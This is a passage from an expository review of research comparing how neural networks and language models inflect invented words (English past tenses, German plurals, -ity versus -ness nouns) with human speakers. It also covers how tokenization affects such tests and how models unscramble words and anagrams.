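The correlations may also slightly overstate how well the rule model fits. Albright and Hayes chose the verbs so that its predictions would vary widely, and a wide spread tends to raise a correlation. They also switched off one part of the model after seeing the results. That part stops a few past tenses like "burnt" and "learnt" from making "prant" an acceptable past tense of an invented verb "pran". Participants gave forms like "prant" surprisingly high ratings, so the model fitted the ratings best with that part off. Albright and Hayes suspect the ratings were high because Americans associate "burnt" with literature and find such forms prestigious.

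### A network that learns the real verbs

In 2018, Kirov and Cotterell argued that networks had improved so much that most of Pinker and Prince's objections no longer applied. They used an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. The encoder reads the verb one sound at a time, so it keeps the order of the sounds and can take a word of any length. The decoder then produces the past tense one sound at a time and can use any part of the verb at each step. It gives a probability for each sound, and therefore for a whole form such as "rifed" or "rofe".

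Their data contained 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular. They trained the network on 80 per cent of the verbs and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The rule model of Albright and Hayes learned from the same verbs.

| | Encoder-decoder network | Rule model |
|---|---|---|
| All training verbs | 99.8 | 96.0 |
| Irregular training verbs | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| All test verbs | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Regular test verbs | 98.9 | 100.0 |
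| Irregular test verbs | 28.6 | 0.0 |

All figures are percentages of verbs whose past tense was correct. The total for the test verbs is not very informative, because a program that always added "-ed" correctly would get about 96 per cent of the whole collection right.

The rows for irregular verbs don't separate good models of people from bad ones very well either. Someone who had never heard "thought" wouldn't guess it from "think", and Albright and Hayes designed their model to predict how people treat new verbs, assuming that people know existing irregular forms from memory. The network does have the advantage of storing the exceptions and learning the general pattern in one system, which Pinker and Prince had doubted a network could do well.

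Kirov and Cotterell describe the network's errors as human-like. When the network got an unseen irregular verb wrong, it always made the verb regular, as in "throwed". It also switched between forms of some verbs during training, producing "clinged" after 5 passes through the data, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14 and "clung" after 18. Children also alternate between correct and regularised forms of some verbs.

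Kirov and Cotterell's network made few errors on unseen regular verbs, but these included "thun" for "thinned" and "drooled" for "drawled". "Thun" looks like an extension of "spin" and "spun", and the 1986 network made the same type of error with "pang". Kirov and Cotterell note that children rarely treat a regular verb as irregular.

The network's probabilities for the invented verbs correlated with the production probabilities from Albright and Hayes's experiment, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, against 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule model. The network seemed to match people slightly better than the rule model did, even though it had no built-in knowledge of sounds or rules.

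### The same network from different starting points

Those correlations came from one trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet*, repeated the training 20 times with different random starting weights. They used Albright and Hayes's full set of verbs for ten runs and Kirov and Cotterell's smaller set for the other ten.

All the networks learned the real verbs almost perfectly, with average training accuracies above 99 per cent on both sets. But their correlations with people's production probabilities ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell reported 0.48 for regular forms, near the top of the range, and 0.45 for irregular ones, above the entire range. A single network could therefore seem to match people well or hardly at all, depending on its starting weights.

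In training, each verb has one correct past tense, so a network learns to put almost all its probability on one answer. For "nold", one network gave "nolded" 98.7 per cent and "nelt" 1.2 per cent. If a network gives "rifed" a probability of 0.9990 and "blafed" 0.9985, training from a different starting point might reverse their order. That would change the rank correlation, even though both networks would produce the same forms almost every time.

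Corkery and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on how each network ranked the possible past tenses of a verb. They calculated the share of verbs for which a network's five most probable answers included every past tense that Albright and Hayes had suggested. This share also varied, from 29 to 47 per cent across the 20 networks. The networks nearly always agreed on the most probable form but rarely on the second.

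Instability would matter less if each network represented one person, since people also differ from one another. To test this, the team trained 50 networks on Albright and Hayes's verbs, drew 100 past tenses for each invented verb from each network, and pooled the answers. The table compares this group with the rule model and with the average correlation of ten single networks.

| Human data | Correlation | Forms | Rule model | Single networks, average | 50 networks pooled |
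|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productions | Spearman's ρ | Regular | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Productions | Spearman's ρ | Irregular | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Productions | Pearson's *r* | Regular | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Productions | Pearson's *r* | Irregular | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Ratings | Spearman's ρ | Regular | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Ratings | Spearman's ρ | Irregular | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Ratings | Pearson's *r* | Regular | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
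| Ratings | Pearson's *r* | Irregular | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The rule model fits best in six of the eight rows. Like people, the pooled networks choose irregular forms more often for verbs that resemble many real irregular ones. They also rarely produce strange forms, because the implausible second guesses of single networks differ and so cancel out. But they choose irregular forms too often. They preferred an irregular form for four of the invented verbs, whereas people did so only for "chind", whose past tense they left as "chind". The networks preferred "chound" for that verb.

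The ranking of the models depends on the measure. On production data for regular forms, the pooled networks score higher than the rule model on Spearman's ρ (0.45 against 0.35) but much lower on Pearson's *r* (0.30 against 0.62). The human data are also noisy. If 24 people produced each form, one person's answer changes a probability by about four percentage points, which can easily reorder verbs for which almost everybody chose the regular form. None of the three studies of English reports a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model could reach given this noise, so it's hard to know how far 0.45 is from the best possible score.

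Stopping the training after 10 passes through the data instead of 100 raised the networks' average correlations to 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones. The networks were less certain of their first choices, which made them more like a group of people who disagree. But they got only 6.5 per cent of the real irregular verbs right, while adults know nearly all of them and still hesitate over an invented verb like "rife". With the full training, the networks were more accurate on real verbs but matched people less well on invented ones.

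### German plurals

The regular past tense in English is also by far the most common, so a network that always extended the most common pattern would appear to have learned which pattern is regular. In 1995 Gary Marcus and colleagues argued that German plurals could show whether a network had learned the regular pattern or only the most common one. German has five main plural endings, counting no ending as one, and none applies to a majority of nouns. The ending "-s", as in "Autos", applies to only about 4 per cent, but speakers use it for surnames, abbreviations and recent loanwords. Marcus and colleagues considered "-s" the default and predicted that neural networks would fail to learn this because the ending is so rare.

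McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, tested this with the 24 invented nouns from the 1995 study. Half, such as "Bral" and "Spert", rhyme with real German nouns. The other half, such as "Plaupf" and "Fnöhk", sound unusual, so a default ending should be more common on them. They asked 150 German speakers to fill in the plural in "Das Bral, die ...", where "das" marks the noun as neuter. They then trained 25 encoder-decoder networks, each with different starting weights, on German nouns and their genders, and gave the networks the same 24 words as neuter nouns.

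| Plural ending | People, rhyming words | People, unusual words | Networks, rhyming words | Networks, unusual words | Spearman's ρ across the 24 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 | 0.13 |
| -(e)n | 25.0 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.28 |
| -er | 17.4 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| -s | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| None | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | |

The first four columns of figures are percentages of answers. The networks were 88.8 per cent accurate on real nouns they had not trained on, but their answers for invented nouns differed greatly from people's. When a word sounded unusual, people used "-(e)n" and "-s" more often, while the networks put "-e" on more than nine words in ten.

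None of the correlations was statistically significant, but that alone is weak evidence of a mismatch, because with 24 words a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to pass the usual test. The percentages are much better evidence, since the networks used "-(e)n" for about 5 per cent of the words, compared with about 30 per cent for people.

The human data only partly support Marcus and colleagues. People did use "-s" more for unusual words, but they used it rarely. They also used "-(e)n" more for unusual words, and much more often overall. In the 1995 study, people rated plurals in sentences, some of which used the invented word as a family name. German surnames take "-s", which probably made "-s" seem more acceptable. The prediction about networks was more accurate, although the networks learned the most common ending for nouns like those in the test rather than the most common ending in the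 language, which is "-(e)n". Of the real nouns that rhyme with the test words, 73 per cent take "-e".

Speakers' answers are in some ways harder to explain than the networks'. Only about 3 per cent of the neuter nouns in the training data take "-(e)n", but speakers put it on nearly a third of the invented ones. They also rated "-(e)n" higher than "-e", although they had produced "-e" more often. In a third of cases, speakers rated another plural above the one they had just produced. A network can't match both the plurals speakers produce and the ratings they give with a single set of probabilities, so researchers have to choose which to match.

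The networks' lower-ranked answers were also poor. One network's five most probable plurals for "Spert" were "Sperte", "Spelte", "Spente", "Sperten" and "Fspern", and only the first and fourth keep the noun intact. As with English verbs, the networks were trained on a list with one correct form for each word. McCurdy and colleagues point out that German speakers may hear more than one. Northerners say "Mädels" for "girls" where southerners say "Mädeln", and including such variation in the training data might make a network's probabilities more like people's. A general language model is trained on ordinary text instead of a list of correct forms, so its training data will include at least some of this variation.

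## How do today's language models inflect invented words?

Language models trained on ordinary text can usually inflect an invented word in a way that people accept. In 2025, several chatbots formed the plurals of invented nouns in four languages about as accurately as adults did. Models match people's choices much less well when two forms are possible. When GPT-4 turned invented adjectives like "cormasive" into nouns, its choice of ending agreed with most people's less than half the time.

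### ChatGPT in four languages

In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, on invented words in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. They made 50 English verbs by changing one or two letters of real irregular verbs, and 28 volunteers gave the past tenses by completing a sentence about what people did yesterday. For German, 21 volunteers gave plurals for 174 nouns generated by a program that imitates the spelling of real words. Five Tamil speakers gave past tenses for 123 verbs. One speaker was enough for Turkish because its endings follow fixed sound rules.

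An answer counted as correct if it was among the five forms that people gave most often. In Turkish, it had to be the one correct form. The team scored each volunteer the same way, against the other volunteers' answers. They also trained several programs built only for inflection. The simplest learns which endings replace which and applies the longest one that fits.

ChatGPT was given six kinds of prompt: no example, one example or several, each with and without the surrounding sentences. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

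| Task | People | ChatGPT, worst prompt | ChatGPT, best prompt | Simple ending learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English past tense | 87.6 | 58.4 | 82.8 | 100 |
| German plural | 87.9 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 94.3 |
| Tamil past tense | 43.9 | 0 | 43.4 | 61.5 |
| Turkish noun ending | | 3.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 |

Weissweiler and colleagues concluded that claims of human-like language skills were premature. ChatGPT did score lower than much simpler programs, but the scores are a poor measure of how human-like a model is. For all 50 English verbs, the most common human answer was the regular past tense, so a program that always added "-ed" correctly would score 100 per cent. People scored lower because some chose forms that few others did. In German, five accepted answers cover most plausible endings, so a model could score well while preferring quite different plurals from people.

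ChatGPT often inflected a similar real word instead of the invented one, giving "did" as the past tense of "dedo", "fried" for "fride" and, in German, "Ozeane" (oceans) as the plural of "Ozeak". Weissweiler and colleagues call this a real-word bias and found it most often in English and German. They suggest that a model with more training data in a language knows more real words that resemble any invented one. The way they made the English verbs probably contributed, since this mistake is more likely when a verb is one letter away from a real one.

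In German, the networks that McCurdy and colleagues trained on noun lists put "-e" on too many words, whereas ChatGPT often used "-en" or "-s" where people preferred "-e". German speakers extend "-en" and "-s" most readily to new words, so ChatGPT reproduced a real tendency but exaggerated it.

### Number of speakers or complexity of grammar?

By 2025, chatbots did much better on a simpler task. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested 40 adults per language and six models on the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. They made the nouns by changing the first consonant of real words, as in the English "bocket" and "rospital". The models were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and the older masked model BERT.

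BERT failed almost completely, giving answers such as "tree" and "child", probably because it fills a hidden position with a single token and an invented plural usually needs several. With BERT excluded, the models' overall accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. Four of the models scored 100 per cent in Spanish, and in English the models did significantly better than people.

The team wanted to know why models do better in some languages than in others. They used each language's number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text, which the companies don't publish, and measured its complexity with a score from a database of grammatical features.

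| Language | Speakers, millions | Complexity score | People, per cent correct | Models' rank, excluding BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 0.29 | 84.8 | 2 |
| Spanish | 488 | 0.41 | 95.7 | 1 |
| Greek | 12 | 0.49 | 94.8 | 3 |
| Catalan | 8 | 0.42 | 90.9 | 4 |

The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the language's complexity did. The regression on speakers had an Akaike information criterion of 277.9, against 290.7 for the one on complexity (lower is better). In the clearest example, the models did significantly worse in Catalan than in Spanish, which has nearly the same complexity score but far more speakers.

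Four languages are too few to settle the question, though. The best-fitting regression had a baseline, an effect for number of speakers, an effect for complexity and an interaction between the two. Those four adjustable numbers are enough to reproduce any four language averages exactly, so little weight should go to the prediction Pantelidou and colleagues draw from the regression, that models should do better in the more complex of two equally large languages. They also cite a 2024 study by Dang and colleagues of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in six languages, which found that complexity was what mattered, particularly how predictable a language's inflected forms are.

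The complexity score also describes a whole grammar, while the test covers only plurals. Many of the Catalan errors were spelling errors, such as "fronjes" for "fronges", which have little to do with how many categories Catalan marks on its verbs.

As in the 2023 study, accuracy here is different from human-likeness. The only accepted plural of "sungus" was "sunguses", so anyone who wrote "sungi" by analogy with "fungi" was marked wrong. People also lost points for typing errors and for writing "computer" instead of "fomputer". The chatbots did not substitute real words. They included ChatGPT-3.5, so the easier task may explain part of the improvement since 2023. Much stronger models have come out since these tests, and this kind of test can hardly distinguish them because so many scores were already 100 per cent.

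### Cormasivity or cormasiveness?

Words with two acceptable forms are harder. English can turn adjectives into nouns by adding "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" ("availability"), and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"). Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" and "attractiveness", or "curiosity" and "nervousness".

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used these endings to study how a language model handles new words. They generated 50 invented adjectives for each of the four, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". They mainly tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could check that none of the invented adjectives or their nouns occurred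 in it.

They put each adjective into 12 prompts. Some asked for a noun, while others gave only the adjective and an arrow. They added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the "-ity" form, did the same for the "-ness" form, and counted the form with the higher total as GPT-J's choice.

To interpret the choices, they compared GPT-J with two much simpler models of how people form words, both fitted to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile and not to GPT-J's answers:

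- **The rule model** is the one that Albright and Hayes built for the English past tense, which applies the most reliable of its many rules.
- **The analogy model**, called the Generalized Context Model, learns no rules. It stores all the examples and adds up how similar the new adjective is to the stored adjectives that take "-ity", and then to those that take "-ness". The ending with the larger total wins.

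Each model came in two versions. One counted each different word once, however common it was, which linguists call counting by types. The other counted every occurrence, which they call counting by tokens. Here "token" means an occurrence of a word, not a piece of one.

The table gives the percentage of invented adjectives on which each version made the same choice as GPT-J, averaged over the prompts.

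| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The first two rows can't distinguish the rule account from the analogy account, because all four versions always chose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish". Rules and analogy predict the same thing when a pattern has few exceptions, so Hofmann and colleagues distrust earlier studies that inferred rules from a model's good grammar.

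In the other two rows, the analogy model that counts every occurrence fits best. The invented adjective "pepulative" shows why. Among real adjectives ending in "-lative", 88 have a noun in "-ity" and 27 have one in "-ness", so counting each word once favours "pepulativity". But one of its closest neighbours is "manipulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. Counting every occurrence therefore favours "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also chose.

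The advantage of analogy is smaller than the study's conclusions suggest. For "-ive", the best analogy model beat the best rule model by 2.6 points, about one adjective in 50, and the difference was not significant. The evidence for analogy comes mainly from "-ous". Even there, GPT-J disagreed with the best model on 30 per cent of the adjectives, compared with about half for random guessing, so both accounts leave much of its behaviour unexplained.

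### Does GPT-J store the words it has seen?

Analogy needs remembered examples, so Hofmann and colleagues also tested GPT-J on 48,995 real adjectives from the Pile. It preferred the noun that was more common in its training text 89.5 per cent of the time. For adjectives ending in "-ive", where the ending alone is a poor guide to which noun is more common, the figure was 84.2 per cent.

Another test used adjectives for which the Pile contains only the "-ity" noun or only the "-ness" noun, and measured how much higher a probability GPT-J gave that noun than the missing one. It compared nouns that occur up to 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. If a rule produces "selfishness" afresh each time, its frequency should make no difference. But the gap in probability was larger for the frequent nouns with all ten adjective endings and every prompt. The gap grew most for endings where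 "-ity" and "-ness" compete. How evenly an ending's nouns were split between "-ity" and "-ness" in the Pile explained 75 per cent of the variation in this increase.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't use rules for any of these adjectives. The result is good evidence that GPT-J stores many regular nouns, which contradicts theories in which memory holds only exceptions. But GPT-J could still remember the nouns it has seen and apply a rule to new adjectives. Only the invented adjectives could test that, and both accounts predict the same result for those ending in "-able" and "-ish".

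### Where people and models part

For the comparison with people, 22 native English speakers each chose between the two nouns for 100 of the adjectives, which gave 11 judgements per adjective. The study's preprint (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes how much the speakers agreed with one another. The agreement figure in the table is 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agreed. The other figures are the percentage of adjectives for which each model chose the same noun as most of the speakers.

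| Adjective ending | Agreement among people | Rules, each word once | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 0.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
| -ish | 0.90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| -ive | 0.10 | 72 | 76 | 70 | 63.2 | 44 |
| -ous | 0.05 | 56 | 64 | 52 | 50.3 | 40 |

People's choices best fit the analogy model that counts each word once. Earlier research on people had also suggested that a pattern's productivity depends on how many different words follow it, not on how common those words are. The choices of GPT-J and GPT-4 resemble those of the model that counts every occurrence. For GPT-4, this is clearest with "-ous" adjectives, where that model agreed with GPT-4 80 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the model that counts each word once.

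Hofmann and colleagues say that people can set aside the frequencies of individual words when they judge new ones, and that language models seem unable to. Janet B. Pierrehumbert, one of the study's two senior researchers, suggests in Ravindran (2025), *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert*, that this failure to build a human-like mental dictionary probably contributes to the models' need for so much training data.

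The human data are very noisy, however. For "-ive" and "-ous" adjectives, people agreed hardly more often than chance, so many majorities must have been 6 to 5 or 7 to 4, and one or two different volunteers could have reversed them. If all the volunteers had chosen at random, no model could reliably have beaten 50 per cent. Across the 100 adjectives with these endings, the analogy model matched the majority on 70 when it counted each word once and on 61 when it counted every occurrence. That difference of nine adjectives is weak evidence for a claim about the human mind, though earlier research supports the claim.

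The same goes for the finding that GPT-4 was less human-like than the older and much smaller GPT-J. GPT-4 matched the majority on 42 of the 100 adjectives, and random guessing would score that low or lower about once in 15 tries. The two models were also tested differently, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities and the researchers instead asked GPT-4 which noun it preferred. Part of the difference could come from prompting, which Hu and Levy found to be less reliable than reading off probabilities.

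A second comparison used 2,835 rare words from an older collection of familiarity ratings. People rate a rare word such as "precancellation" as fairly familiar, apparently because they recognise its parts. On average, they rated words that divide into known parts as more familiar than words that don't, but GPT-J gave the divisible words slightly lower probabilities than the others.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute GPT-J's result to frequency, because the indivisible words are somewhat more common in the Pile (4,285 occurrences on average, compared with 4,094). That difference is small, and length may also matter, since words built from several parts tend to be long and long words often have more tokens.

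### How BabyLM turned the two studies into scores

The 2025 BabyLM Challenge used the English verbs from the ChatGPT study and the invented adjectives from the GPT-J study. Both studies had counted how often a model gave an acceptable or popular answer, but Charpentier and colleagues correlated the model's probabilities with the share of volunteers who preferred each form. They kept the verb test hidden until two weeks before the deadline so teams could not tune their models to it.

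A correlation takes into account the share of people who choose each form, while counting matches with the majority answer does not. If 55 per cent of people choose "veeded" and 95 per cent choose the regular form of another verb, a human-like model should also be less sure about "veeded". But a correlation can score a model that always agrees with the majority below one that guesses.

Suppose people and a model choose between two past tenses, one of them regular, for each of four invented verbs. The table shows the percentage of people who choose the regular form, and the probability the model gives that form as a percentage of the total it gives both.

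| Verb | Regular form | Irregular form | People choosing regular | Model's share for regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vink | vinked | vank | 60 | 90 |
| smeed | smeeded | smed | 70 | 95 |
| drell | drelled | drelt | 80 | 75 |
| crive | crived | crove | 90 | 80 |

The model prefers the regular form of all four verbs, and so do most people, so by the counting method it scores 100 per cent. For the correlation, the distances from the average (75 for people and 85 for the model) are −15, −5, 5 and 15 for people, and 5, 10, −10 and −5 for the model. Their products add up to −250 and their squares to 500 and 250, so

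$$r = \frac{-250}{\sqrt{500 \times 250}} \approx -0.71$$

The correlation is negative because the model's preferences are strongest for "vink" and "smeed", the two verbs on which people are most divided. A correlation ignores the averages of both columns, so it doesn't reflect that all the model's figures are on the correct side of 50.

The correlation depends on which forms are included. With all eight forms, such as "vank" at 40 per cent for people and 10 per cent for the model, the same data give +0.83. Most of the variation is now between popular and unpopular forms, and the model predicts that difference correctly. When each word has exactly two forms whose shares add up to 100 per cent, a model that always favours the majority form can't have a negative correlation in such a pool, because the human and model shares for each form are always on the same side of 50 per cent.

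Charpentier and colleagues mention the model's probability for each form, which fits the pooled calculation better but doesn't rule out the other. A negative score may reflect only small differences in confidence if the calculation uses one form per word, but if it pools both nouns formed from each adjective, a negative score means that the model sometimes preferred the noun most people rejected.

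The adjectives raise another problem if all four endings go into one correlation. On average, people chose "-ness" for 95 per cent of the "-ish" adjectives and 18 per cent of the "-able" ones. People's choices for half the words are close to random, but a model that had learned only the "-ish" and "-able" patterns would still get a fairly high score, without matching anybody's preferences for "cormasive". *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* reports adjective scores of up to 90 per cent and calls them accuracies, although the organisers define the score as a correlation.

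With only 11 judgements per adjective, the noise ceiling is also below a correlation of 1.

### Invented words in pieces

An invented word usually reaches the model as several tokens. Suppose that a tokenizer cuts "cormasivity" into "cor", "mas" and "ivity", and "cormasiveness" into "cor", "mas", "ive" and "ness". Suppose also that the model gives these pieces the following probabilities, each one given the pieces before it:

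| Form | cor | mas | Ending | Whole word | Surprisal | Surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cormasivity | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.20 (ivity) | 0.000004 | 17.9 bits | 6.0 bits |
| cormasiveness | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.50 × 0.30 (ive, ness) | 0.000003 | 18.3 bits | 4.6 bits |

Both words are extremely improbable, mainly because of the invented stem. The stem lowers both probabilities by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the two forms. Probabilities for different adjectives aren't directly comparable, however, because one invented stem may be a thousand times less probable than another. Dividing each form's probability by the total for its pair removes this difference and gives 57 per cent for "cormasivity" and 43 per cent for "cormasiveness". Without that step, a correlation over many adjectives would partly measure how improbable their stems are under the model.

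Dividing by the number of tokens is a bad idea here, as the last column shows. It makes "cormasiveness" look better, although the model gives it a lower probability, because the low log-probabilities of "cor" and "mas" are averaged over four tokens instead of three. Hofmann and colleagues summed the log-probabilities without dividing.

With summed log-probabilities, a longer form loses only as much as its extra pieces are hard to predict. If "ness" had a probability of 0.9 after "ive", it would add only 0.15 bits. Length does matter in other ways:

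- **Different cuts.** The tokenizer may split the stem differently in the two forms, for example "corm" and "as" in one and "cor" and "mas" in the other. The stem then no longer cancels, and the comparison partly reflects how the tokenizer happened to cut the letters.
- **Unfinished words.** The probability of the letters "ved" includes every longer word that begins with the same tokens, unless the researchers also require the word to end there. This tends to favour short irregular forms over "veeded".

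It is unclear how much tokenization matters in practice. Weissweiler and colleagues found no significant difference in ChatGPT's accuracy between invented words with more tokens and those with fewer. But their test would have missed small shifts in preference, because ChatGPT wrote out its answers and nearly any common form counted as right. Tokenization probably matters more in small models. In *Linguistic Units as Tokens*, Fusco, Piccini Bianchessi and colleagues (2025) argue that it directly shapes what a model can learn from limited data. They compare four ways of splitting words for BabyLM, including one that takes account of meaningful parts such as stems and endings.

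The pieces of an invented word can also give a model clues about its grammar. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) tested how many sentences a small model needs before it can use a new word grammatically, for instance with "herself" instead of "himself". If a new word contained the piece "ous", which usually occurs at the end of adjectives, a model could infer something about the word before seeing it in a sentence. They therefore represented each new word by a single token that occurred nowhere else in the training text, so the models could learn about it only from the sentences they added. For some kinds of grammar, even repeated examples with the same structure were not enough for the models to learn to use the word correctly.

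A wug test can't represent the invented word as a single new token, because the model needs the word's spelling to choose between "ved" and "veeded", or between "-ity" and "-ness", and a new token contains no information about spelling. Any wug test of a standard language model therefore also partly tests how its tokenizer splits unfamiliar words.

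## Do models unscramble words the way people do?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the same scrambled words are hard for language models and for people. Researchers have counted how many words models can unscramble, and psychologists have long studied how people solve anagrams, but little research connects the two. In the closest comparison, which used a different letter puzzle, the New York Times Spelling Bee, models were only somewhat more likely to miss the words that many people missed.

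Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 BabyLM Challenge tests unscrambling, so its results can't show whether models unscramble words the way people do. Some other benchmarks shorten "word unscrambling" to WU, which is easy to confuse with the "WUG" in BabyLM's 2025 results. WUG refers to the tests with invented words such as "veed" and "cormasive". Padovani and colleagues, for instance, report near-zero or negative WUG scores for their models, but those scores concern word endings, not jumbled letters.

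### Five ways to disguise a word

The early results come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on its 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3. The researchers took the 10,000 most common English words of 5 to 14 letters, altered each one in five ways, and had GPT-3 write the original word. In the table, "possible orders" is the number of ways the rule allows the example's letters to be arranged, and the last two columns give the percentage of correct answers.

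| Disguise | Example | Answer | Possible orders | No solved examples in the prompt | 100 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | succession | 1 | 8.26 | 67.2 |
| Reversed word | stcejbo | objects | 1 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Cycled letters | lyinevitab | inevitably | 10 | 3.66 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt | opponent | 24 | 8.91 | 39.7 |
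| Anagram, first and last letters fixed | criroptuon | corruption | 10,080 | 2.28 | 15.1 |

The eight inner letters of "corruption" include two o's and two r's, so they have 8!/(2 × 2) = 10,080 different orders. The four middle letters of "opponent" have only 24, which helps explain why GPT-3 did better on that kind of anagram. But the size of the search can't be the main difficulty, because GPT-3 almost never solved reversed words, which have only one possible solution and which a person can solve by reading the letters from right to left.

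GPT-3 probably did not memorise the answers. The researchers searched its training text for pairs such as "alaok = koala" and found mostly trivial ones such as "kayak = kayak". GPT-3 also scored near zero when the prompt contained no solved examples, which suggests that it learned the tasks from such examples.

### Why models can't see letters directly

A tokenizer turns each token into an ID number, and the model looks up a list of values, called an embedding, for that number, so it never receives the letters. GPT-3's tokens covered about 0.7 words on average, so a common word like "corruption" may be a single token, while "criroptuon" breaks into several. To match the scrambled word to the original, a model must have learned which letters each token stands for. The inserted symbols probably made GPT-3's task easier because they forced the tokenizer to separate the letters.

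Models learn a good deal about spelling from ordinary text, and larger models learn more, according to research reviewed in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026). However, *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that embeddings hold incomplete information about letters, especially those after the first, and that the model's middle and later layers reconstruct what is missing. A model can spell a word out correctly and still fail to reverse it, because it has learned spelling out as a separate task.

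In *CharBench* (2025), models did worse on questions about positions within a word when the token containing the letter was longer. Errors in counting letters depended little on tokens and more on the length of the word and the number to be counted. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that random strings were easier than English words in 23 comparisons and harder in only two, and attributes this to how the tokenizer splits them. Scrambled words also tend to split into short tokens, so a model may have better access to their letters than to the letters of the answer.

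### From GPT-4 to current models

By 2023 the strongest model could read text in which every word was scrambled. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) used 418 sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. They shuffled all the letters of each word, all but the first, or all but the first and last.

The score is based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. If a scrambled sentence is 40 edits from the original and the model's version is two edits away, the model has recovered 95 per cent. GPT-4 recovered more than 95 per cent under all three scrambling schemes. The other models did much worse when all the letters moved.

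These scores aren't comparable with GPT-3's, because a sentence about a golf tournament gives clues to every word in it. Cao and colleagues describe the single-word task as closer to a wordplay puzzle. Small models still do badly on it. *See the Text* (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 3,200 scrambled words, giving it the letters as an image instead of as tokens. Accuracy rose by less than a point, so image input is not enough for a model of that size. The best model in the comparison reached only 12.5 per cent.

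Model size affects how well language models unscramble words. In *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 generally did better than the 8-billion version, though both had trouble with longer words. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) still lists unscrambling under "known failures", but its categories are based on a 2022 benchmark, and the label is out of date for the strongest models.

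The best evidence comes from British cryptic crosswords, where each clue combines a definition with wordplay, often an anagram. In *Darmok*, Chatterjee (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra all seven puzzles from the October 2026 *Times* championship, three times each. It got all 630 answers right, taking a median of four and a half minutes per puzzle. The winner of the human final took just over ten minutes, and three of the five finalists made a mistake.

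GPT-6 Astra must therefore have answered every anagram among those clues correctly. It may not have unscrambled them all, since a solver can sometimes get the answer from the definition and the crossing letters. But a model that got all 630 of these clues right is unlikely to be poor at anagrams.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

A model without a reasoning stage has to start its answer immediately, so it must find and rearrange the letters inside the network. A reasoning model can write "c, r, i, r, o, p, t, u, o, n" first, which likely makes each letter its own token. It can then propose "corruption", check the letters and try again if they don't match, much like someone solving the puzzle with pencil and paper.

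*REASONING GYM* (2025) has more than 100 kinds of task, including jumbled and reversed words. On the easy settings, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini scored high on most tasks, while strong models without reasoning failed on many.

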